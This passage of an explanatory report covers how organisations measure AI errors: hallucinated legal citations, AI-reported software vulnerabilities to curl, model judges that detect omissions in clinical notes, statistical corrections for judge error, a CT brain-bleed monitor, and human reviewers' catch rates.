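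If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing an invented one at the lower error rate and a 74% chance at the higher. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which makes checking harder. Both error rates are minimums, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that failed to support the argument.

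A single document can be far worse than the average. In a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one lawyer's brief did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client.

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have claimed that connecting a model to a legal database largely solves the problem. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. This was better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but far short of the companies' claims. These rates are per answer, so they can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' rate per citation. They also cover more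 kinds of error, since an answer can cite a real case and still describe the law wrongly.

An auditor should also look at unanswered questions, because a tool can lower its hallucination rate per question just by answering less often. The study's preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave refusals or other incomplete answers to more than 60%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions but gave complete answers to fewer than 40%, so more than two in five of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

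The products have changed since then, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about applying the results to current versions. In a more recent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions in 2025 without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal products got 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT got 80%. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers working without AI.

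Even so, this is weak evidence that legal research tools have stopped inventing things. An answer can lose marks for accuracy without containing an invention, so the roughly 20% shortfall isn't a hallucination rate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the published results are more likely to be good ones. There is also evidence against the tools from a court case, *Farris* (April 2026), in which a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. According to LLRX, he appears to have used it after August 2025. A law firm that wants a current hallucination rate for its own tool will have to trace a sample of the tool's citations itself.

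### Software vulnerabilities reported by AI

AI systems also search computer code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Someone who receives a vulnerability report can often find out whether the problem is real by running the reporter's demonstration and seeing whether the program fails. An expert also has to judge whether an attacker could use the problem to do any harm.

The best public record of invented findings comes from curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, used to find that about one security report in six described a real vulnerability. In a talk reported by LWN, he said the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30 by early 2026 because people hoping for a reward of up to $10,000 were sending in reports that AI had made up. The project stopped offering rewards on 1 February.

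The made-up reports then almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put the confirmed share back at 15% to 16%, even though nearly every report now involved AI. The number of reports had meanwhile doubled from its 2025 level. The time it takes to find one real vulnerability depends on the confirmed share:

hours of checking per real vulnerability = hours per report ÷ share of reports confirmed

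If each report takes three hours to check, finding a real vulnerability takes 18 hours when one report in six is real and 75 hours when one in 25 is. But a higher share of real reports doesn't necessarily mean less work. If the project received 100 reports in 2025, four of them real, and now receives 200, 31 of them real, it has 169 reports of something other than a vulnerability to deal with, up from 96. Many of those describe ordinary bugs that are worth fixing, which also takes work. Stenberg wrote later in 2026 that all of curl's key maintainers were overloaded.

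In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities from its OSS Scanner service. Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix suggested in the last report would have created the vulnerability that the report described. How good the other results are depends on what counts as a spurious finding. If any real problem counts as correct, the scanner was right 91% of the time. If only a vulnerability counts, it was right 11% of the time. That falls to 9% if the severity also has to match, because the maintainers downgraded one of the five vulnerabilities. The curl project had also recently raised its requirements for what counts as a vulnerability,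 so some of these reports might have qualified a year earlier.

In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found an estimated 6,202 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. Experts, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high-severity or critical. Anthropic therefore projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that serious. This projection holds only if the assessed reports are typical of the rest.

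Others have been sceptical. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that developers had fixed almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic had not released the details. VulnCheck, a security company, later questioned an updated claim of 91.4%. Five months into the project, Anthropic's public list showed 202 findings as fixed and a larger number as withdrawn or duplicates. VulnCheck also pointed to five Mythos findings in curl, which the maintainers had judged to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

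This doesn't refute Anthropic's figure. A duplicate is a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so only the withdrawn findings count against the model, and a slow repair may just mean that the developers are busy. The curl result is harder to reconcile with the figure. If 90.6% of findings were valid in every project, the chance of at least three false alarms among five would be under 1%. But curl is one project that critics picked out after seeing the result, and its developers have already removed many of the flaws that are easy to find. As with tests for a rare disease, a larger share of the reports will be false when there are fewer real flaws to find. A company considering such a scanner should therefore have its own developers check a random sample of reports on its own code.

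### Why a high confirmed share reveals nothing about misses

Suppose a program contains 200 vulnerabilities. One scanner reports ten, and developers confirm nine of them. Another reports 400, and developers confirm 160.

| | Reports | Confirmed | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 10 | 9 | 90% | 4.5% |
| Second scanner | 400 | 160 | 40% | 80% |

The first scanner has by far the higher share of confirmed reports, but its ten reports miss 191 vulnerabilities. Similarly, a clinical note that contains only the patient's name has no hallucinations but omits everything else the doctor needs.

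The two error rates also tend to move in opposite directions. If maintainers complain about false alarms, a scanner's developer can raise the confirmed share by reporting only the most certain findings, but some real vulnerabilities will then go unreported. Missing those could do more harm than the false alarms did. Anthropic's scanner sent trivial reports to curl, but it also led to the discovery of one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Whenever a vendor changes a system to reduce false alarms, the organisation should estimate the misses again, for example by planting known flaws.

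## Using a second model to check the first

Tracing every claim in a document back to its source takes so much expert time that an organisation can do it only for a sample of documents. A model judge, a second AI model that looks for errors in the first one's output, can check all of them. Checking 50,000 clinical notes with the judges described below would cost between about $200 and $22,500. But judges also make errors, and they are much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information.

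### How a model judge works

To check a clinical note, the organisation gives the judge the transcript of the consultation, the note, and an instruction, for example to decide whether the transcript supports everything in the note. The judge returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors. If it returns a score, the organisation also has to choose a threshold for flagging notes, such as 7 or less out of 10.

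The inputs limit what the judge can find. If the scribe transcribes "15 mg" as "50 mg" and the judge checks the note against that transcript, the two will match and the judge can't detect the error. The judge therefore needs a transcript that somebody made separately. The judge's instruction matters just as much. In the census of three scribes, changing it more than tripled the number of notes that failed.

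The threshold determines both the share of flawed notes the judge flags (its detection rate, or sensitivity) and the share of clean notes it flags (its false-alarm rate). One judge that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 99.0% of the notes with an omission, but also 98.7% of the clean ones.

### A benchmark of notes with one known error

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues at the evaluation company Composo released a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair consists of a clean note and a copy with one error. Clinicians' own notes omit too much to serve as the clean version, so AI models repaired a reference note for each consultation until it contained the important facts in the transcript.

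Removing a fact was difficult because notes repeat information. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a check by other AI models, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. They excluded these attempts. They also deliberately made some copies that kept a fragment or a full restatement of the fact elsewhere in the note. The main tests used 495 pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, based on 112 clean notes.

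The researchers tested eight simple judges, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs covered every combination of three choices:

- whether to check only that the note was accurate, or also that it was complete
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask the model once, or eight times and combine the answers

The first test measured how often a judge rated a note containing an error below the same note without it, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 50%. The eight judges scored 79% to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

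This test overstates how well the judges would perform in ordinary use, where there is no clean version of the same note to compare with. On single notes, the design with the best ranking score flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

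### Why rewording the instruction didn't help much

An omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier experiment outside medicine, which found the same weakness even when models had both the original and edited documents.

The judge in Composo's product was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made no useful difference. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, and the false-alarm rate was 12.1% with every wording. Asking the model eight times helped slightly. The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the versions that score better, but the improvements disappeared on consultations that had not been used to tune the instruction.

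Giving the model more room to reason before answering helped more, raising one simple judge's ranking score for omissions from 57% to 67%. Its score for added or altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores did not close.

Another company's model showed the same weakness. When the researchers ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, it scored 95% and 96% on added or altered content but 55% and 68% on omissions. One of these designs flagged 19% to 21% of single notes with an omission, at false-alarm rates below 4%, so simple judges may not all be as poor as those in the main test.

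### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. In their first method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks the note for each of about 38 facts and flags it if any critical fact is missing.

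The final rule for flagging a note affects how many omissions the check finds. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing allergy barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, flagging those with a missing critical fact found 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging those whose average fell below a threshold, with the same false-alarm rate.

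The second method puts the whole procedure into a single instruction that the rewriting software produced. It performed poorly until the researchers gave the model enough room to list and check all the facts. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

| Judge | Ranking score, added or altered content | Ranking score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
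|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact checks | 66.1% | 79.5% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single instruction | 97.8% | 67.0% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Separate fact checks cost $0.45 a note, about ten times as much as the single instruction, but they show which fact is missing, so a clinician knows what to look for. They are poor at detecting inventions, because an invented drug doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the note. An organisation that uses them needs another judge for inventions.

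Both methods still miss most omissions, though they found a larger share of the critical ones (39.7% and 58.9%). In 57 notes, a fact was missing from the section where it belonged but appeared elsewhere. The separate checks flagged none of these notes, and the single instruction flagged four. Some of these omissions may not matter to someone who reads the whole note, but a doctor who looks only under "allergies" would still be misled.

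A physician who was also an author of the study reviewed ten notes on which the separate checks and the best simple judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had given which verdict, the physician sided with the separate checks every time. The researchers built the benchmark by listing facts much as their recommended method does, which could favour that method. A cruder fact-listing judge with different instructions had a similar ranking score, so any such advantage probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The researchers also settled both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

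### The same judges on commercial scribes' notes

Real errors are less clear-cut than planted ones, so Fox and colleagues ran three judges on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. Their earlier review had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge | Benchmark: detection | Benchmark: false alarms | Scribes' notes: detection | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
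|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple design | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate fact checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose for every judge, because a real note can lack several facts, while each benchmark note lacked only one. Some of the "false alarms" are probably correct, since the earlier review was strict and would have missed some omissions. A clinic that copied the single instruction and its threshold would still have to handle flags on nearly half of its apparently clean notes.

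With a lower threshold, the single instruction found 32.2% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same 261 notes, so the instruction would probably do a little worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a buyer who ranked scribes by their flag rates could be ranking them by how often the judge wrongly flagged their notes.

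The separate checks flagged 45 of the 87 notes that had a verified omission. In about three quarters of those 45, the flagged omission matched the one found in the earlier review. The flags are useful for correcting individual notes, but the flag rate can't be taken as an error rate.

### Correcting the flag rate

An organisation can estimate the true share of flawed notes from the judge's flag rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Some flags come from flawed notes and the rest from clean ones:

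flag rate = share flawed × detection rate + (1 − share flawed) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

share flawed = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 24.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7% flags 6% of a clinic's notes. The estimated share of notes with an omission is (6 − 2.7) ÷ (24.6 − 2.7), or about 15%. In 1,000 notes, that means 150 with an omission. The judge flags 37 of these, along with 23 clean notes. The other 113 are among the 940 unflagged notes, so about 12% of unflagged notes still have an omission, which is only slightly lower than the 15% for all notes.

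The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. Here are the estimates for the separate fact checks and for the best of the simple judges:

| Observed flag rate | Judge with 24.6% detection, 2.7% false alarms | Judge with 8.3% detection, 6.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | −83% |
| 6% | 15% | −28% |
| 7% | 20% | 28% |
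| 8% | 24% | 83% |

Each one-point increase in the flag rate raises the estimate by about 5 percentage points with the better judge and by 56 with the worse one. Half of the estimates from the worse judge are impossible.

The estimate of 15% is also uncertain, because the false-alarm rate behind it comes from just three flags among 112 clean notes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%. At 0.9%, the estimate would be 22%, and at 7.6% it would be below zero. A clinic that wants to measure a low error rate this way therefore needs a large set of clean notes.

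The same thing happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often AI systems recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced such results with zero. That is reasonable as long as readers know that zero means there were too few cases to measure with this judge, rather than none at all.

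A clinic can also be misled if it corrects the judge's results with error rates measured on other notes. Suppose 15% of the clinic's notes have an omission and the separate fact checks perform as they did on the commercial scribes' notes. The checks will flag about 27% of the notes. If the clinic corrects that figure with the benchmark's error rates, it will conclude that 110% of its notes have an omission. The clinic has to measure the error rates on its own notes, using experts who can't see the judge's verdicts.

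### When expert reading alone is more precise

If experts have to label notes to measure the judge's errors, the organisation might do better to use those labels to check the system directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when each approach is more precise, assuming that the judge can process unlimited cases and only human labels are limited. On one public set of chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested beat direct human checking, but a small GPT model did on an easier set.

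By their formula, the judge with 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms is far from accurate enough. If 15% of notes have an omission, correcting its flag rate takes about eight times as many expert-read notes as counting the omissions experts find in a random sample. The correction uses the expert readings only to measure the judge, not as direct evidence about the notes.

### Prediction-powered inference

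Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on all the notes with an expert reading of a small random sample. It starts from the judge's flag rate and adds the average gap between the experts and the judge:

estimate = flag rate on all notes + (experts' rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 notes. Experts read a random sample of 400 from the 10,000 and find omissions in 16%, while the judge had flagged 7% of the same 400. The estimated omission rate for all 10,000 notes is 6% + (16% − 7%), or 15%. This is slightly lower than the experts' figure because the sample had a higher share of flagged notes than the full set, and so probably more omissions.

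A later version, PPI++, allows for a weak judge. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, it takes the experts' rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the two flag rates:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + weight × (flag rate on all notes − flag rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The software chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the judge in this example, that weight would be about 0.5, giving an estimate of 15.5%.

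The next table shows roughly how many expert readings would be needed without a judge to match 400 readings with each method. It assumes 10,000 notes, 15% of which have an omission.

| Judge | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% detection, 2.7% false alarms | 50 readings | 450 readings |
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 600 readings | 1,000 readings |

PPI++ is the better choice for a clinic that can draw a random sample of its own notes. A good judge would cut the clinic's reading by more than half, and a poor one helps little but does no great harm. Today's omission judges reduce the reading only slightly.

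The sample has to be random. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer if the expert-read notes have a different error rate from the rest, as they would in an enriched sample. The older correction still works in that case, provided that the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both sets.

That condition often fails when an organisation compares two systems. Fiedler tested judges on two language models' answers to biology questions, and the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them gave a confident result that favoured the wrong model. A clinic comparing two scribes should therefore have experts read a sample from each.

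### Stanford's monitor for a brain-bleed detector

A second model can also check a system that reads images. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to look for bleeding in the skull on head CT scans, as does the commercial product they wanted to monitor. Each model examines the scan separately, and the radiologist sees how many agree with the product. The method doesn't require access to the product's inner workings, which vendors rarely give.

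The Stanford researchers tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is a useful warning, since the product was wrong about four times as often when at least one model disagreed. But all five models agreed with the product in 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. The preprint describes these cases as a small percentage, which is true of all scans (about 5%) but not of the errors the monitor is supposed to catch. In 117 of the 138, the product seems to have reported no bleeding, which would make them missed detections. The preprint doesn't state this, but its accuracy figures fit only that reading.

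Alerting radiologists whenever one model disagreed would interrupt them on 45% of the scans. The researchers therefore advised less confidence in a positive result only if two or fewer of the five models agreed with it, and in a negative result only if none agreed. They then estimated the effect at three prevalence levels similar to those in Stanford's emergency, inpatient and outpatient departments.

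| Prevalence | Positive results: relative gain in accuracy | Positive results: false alarms | Negative results: relative gain in accuracy | Negative results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The monitor is good at flagging the product's false positives, especially where bleeding is rare and many positive results are wrong. In the same setting, it is much less useful for finding missed bleeds, because it produces many false alarms (warnings about correct results) for a tiny gain. The gains in both cases are potential, because they assume that a radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags, which the experiment didn't test.

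The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring vendors to make such monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. It also acknowledges that the researchers' monitor performed differently across sex, age and racial groups, and that every new task needs its own labelled scans. The largest version used 18,370 training scans, although a quarter as many gave most of the benefit. Few hospitals could build such a monitor themselves, which is a good argument for placing the duty on vendors.

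Another Stanford team has tried to find missed bleeds by measuring how much a scan differs from scans without bleeding. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previews a conference talk about a test in which a vendor's product had missed 206 of 567 bleeds. The method raised sensitivity from 64% to 75%, or to 81% with a different threshold. At 81%, it found nearly half of the missed bleeds, but the preview describes the increase in false positives only as moderate, so a hospital can't tell from it how many extra scans radiologists would have to review.

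### Errors that both models make

The product in the first Stanford study was wrong on about a fifth of the scans. If the five monitoring models were also wrong on a fifth, and their errors were unrelated, all five would be wrong together on only about one scan in 3,000 (0.2⁵). All five would then probably have matched none of the product's 592 errors, but they matched 138. The scans that all six models got wrong mostly showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. Adding a seventh model trained on similar scans would probably not help much with these, because the images themselves are hard to read.

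Organisations often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a judge from a different company. This guards against a judge that favours its own vendor's output, which is a reasonable worry, but not every judge does this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge shared a vendor with one of the four systems it checked, and its average bias was almost the same for that system as for the others. Changing the vendor also doesn't remove weaknesses that all current models share, such as poor detection of omissions, which Fox and colleagues found in both GPT and Gemini models.

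Giving the judge different information may help more. A judge with the recording can catch a misheard dose that can't be detected from the scribe's transcript, and one with the patient's medication list can flag a drug the patient has never taken. Any remaining shared errors will be among the outputs the judge passed, so experts need to read a random sample of those too.

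## Testing whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most organisations have a person approve what an AI system produces, such as the doctor who signs a draft note. The errors that reach patients or customers are the ones that this person overlooks:

remaining error rate = system's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a human reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose an AI scribe makes a critical error in 1,500 of 50,000 notes, or 3%. If doctors catch 80% of these errors, 300 stay in the records, compared with 1,000 if they catch only a third.

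Few organisations know what share of errors their reviewers catch. *From authoring to editing*, an article about trainee doctors who use AI scribes, points out that human review works only if reviewers are good at it and actually do it. It argues that the published evidence on AI scribes covers neither condition, because studies have concentrated on how much time doctors save and how burdened they feel.

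### Errors planted in draft messages

The closest thing to a measurement of how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written medical text comes from a study of replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues, who also tested the two AI scribes described earlier, published it in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises it. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error, and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

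On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with the errors in all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. People may therefore not share the model judges' particular difficulty catching omissions. But four planted errors are too few to establish this, and the physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message on the screen, whereas doctors usually check clinical notes from memory.

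The clinics based their pass marks on harm, allowing omissions in up to 1% of notes and inventions in up to 2.5%. If two thirds of critical errors in clinical notes also went uncorrected at sign-off, both pass marks would fall to 0.75%.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully than one otherwise would. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people both to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't point out. A radiologist who relies on software to mark nodules may accept a false mark, or look less carefully at a scan with no marks.

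*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explains this behaviour by how people divide their limited attention, giving less of it to a machine that is usually right. That is sensible most of the time, but a reviewer's own experience can then mislead her, because reading less carefully makes her notice fewer errors and the machine seem more reliable. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day and the scribe makes a critical error in 1% of them. She will sign about one note a week with such an error, and if she catches a third of the errors, she will notice one about every three weeks.

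Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Research on visual search has long shown that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An improvement in the system may therefore bring less benefit than the organisation expects. If the scribe's error rate falls from 2% to 1% but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%, the rate of uncaught errors only falls from 0.8% to 0.7%.

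Time pressure makes the problem worse, because a proper check uses up some of the time the system was meant to save. At three minutes a note, checking 20 notes takes an hour. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that an organisation can raise the catch rate by making checks easier, for example by linking each statement in a note to the relevant moment in the recording. However, the next experiments show that a link to a source can also persuade people to accept an error.

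### Experiments with wrong AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggestion for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

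| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings in the first column, rather than wrong suggestions making ratings worse. A product that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusual, so the figures can't predict what happens in an ordinary department.

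Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what physicians thought before they saw the AI's answer, which makes it possible to separate help from harm. The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. The researchers did not plant errors, but the AI made some of its own. The published counts imply these results:

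| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the AI did much more good than harm. But when the AI was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer only a third of the time, about the same catch rate as in the study of draft messages.

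Automation bias explains only some of the 61 AI errors that the physicians failed to overcome. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of these cases, but in the other 44 they had been wrong to begin with. Warning them to be more sceptical would not have helped much with those 44, because a reviewer can't reliably catch an error she would have made herself. For such cases the organisation needs a more expert reviewer or a better source to check against.

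Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they thought no source did. This doesn't prove that the citations caused the change, since a physician who is already unsure may be more likely to see support in a source. Still, a list of references is no substitute for checking whether the cited passage says what the AI claims.

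These physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, so people who see the AI's answer straight away may do worse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI assistance. Adopting a wrong AI answer made a pathologist's diagnosis worse in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), under the study's strict definition of harm. The AI was wrong in just 120 observations, so the low figure mostly reflects the AI's accuracy. Harm occurred in 10% of those 120 observations, compared with 17 of 92 (18%) in the skin study, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. Neither percentage is a miss rate for reviewers, because both leave out cases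 in which the reviewer would have been wrong anyway.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment, a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

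The damage varies so much between tasks that an organisation can't use a catch rate from someone else's study. A cautious planner might assume that reviewers catch a third of the errors until the organisation has measured its own rate.

### Radiology reports before and after editing

Some catch rates reported from practice are much higher than a third. On 21 November 2024, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, an American radiology company, presented data to the FDA on software that drafts the "impression", the summary at the end of a radiology report. *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) covers 3,000 randomly selected reports. The drafts had a clinically significant error rate of 4.8%, which fell to 1.0% after radiologists edited them. That implies a catch rate of 79%.

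| Type of error in the drafts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Missed finding | 1.3% |
| Recommendation | 1.0% |
| Wrong side or part of the body | 0.6% |
| Wrong number | 0.2% |
| Other hallucination | 1.7% |

One draft suggested that fluid in a 55-year-old man's pelvis might have come from a burst ovarian cyst. Another left out a badly swollen bladder that was in the radiologist's own findings.

The catch rate may be high partly because the check is easy. An impression is short, and it summarises findings that the radiologist has just described. But the method may also have inflated the rate. An AI model compared each draft with the final report, and a panel of radiologists then reviewed what it flagged. If the model mainly flagged differences between the two, it could have missed errors that the radiologist left uncorrected, since these appear in both versions. The slides don't explain how the team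 found the errors that remained.

Kottler concluded that AI reporting is probably unsafe without a radiologist but likely to benefit patients overall with one. The 4.8% supports the first conclusion. Supporting the second would require a comparison with impressions that radiologists write without AI, which the slides don't include. Kottler is a part-owner of Radiology Partners, which has an indirect stake in Rad AI, a company that sells reporting software. The figures are for 2024 software, so a department that wants to know its current catch rate has to measure it.

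### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports have a well-established way to measure a catch rate. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. When a screener reports one, the software shows that it was a test, and if the screener lets it through, the software records a miss. The tests also keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop expecting them.

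An organisation can test the people who review AI output in the same way:

1. Collect errors that earlier audits found in the system's real output, including omissions.
2. Insert errors of the same kinds, in the same proportions, into a random sample of drafts.
3. Record whether the reviewer corrects each one before signing.
4. Reveal any missed error immediately and restore the correct text.
5. Report the catch rate separately for each kind and severity of error.

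If the clinics in the running example plant 100 errors in a year, one in every 500 notes, the errors will be too rare to change how doctors read. If doctors catch 40 of them, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. Planting an error in one of every ten notes would give an answer within weeks, but doctors would soon become more alert than usual. The experiments had this problem, since 22% of the drafted replies to patients and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. With 50 doctors, 100 planted errors are an average of two each, so the clinics can't use the results to rank individuals.

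A planted error could reach a patient, so the software has to hold each test note back after sign-off until the correct text is restored. During that time, nobody else should be able to read the note, and it should not be able to trigger a prescription. Someone should keep a list of every planted error and confirm that each one has been removed, as with the planted positives that test the system itself. Urgent cases should never contain planted errors. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Managers should not discipline people for individual misses, because reviewers who fear the tests may start trying to spot them instead of checking for errors.

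A hospital that can't guarantee all this should use invented patients in a separate session, as Biro and colleagues did. The reviewers will know somebody is watching, which probably makes them more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that the person planting them thought of. A made-up wrong dose may stand out more than a real misunderstanding that fits the rest of the note, so errors copied from genuine drafts are better. The test also does not measure mistakes that reviewers introduce when they edit, which add to the remaining error rate.

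### A blind second review

A second expert can instead look for real errors. The organisation keeps the unedited drafts, and the expert checks a random sample of them against the recordings without seeing the signed versions. The organisation then checks whether the first reviewer corrected each error the expert found. This requires a lot of reading, because if 3% of drafts have a critical error, a sample of 400 will include only about 12 of them.

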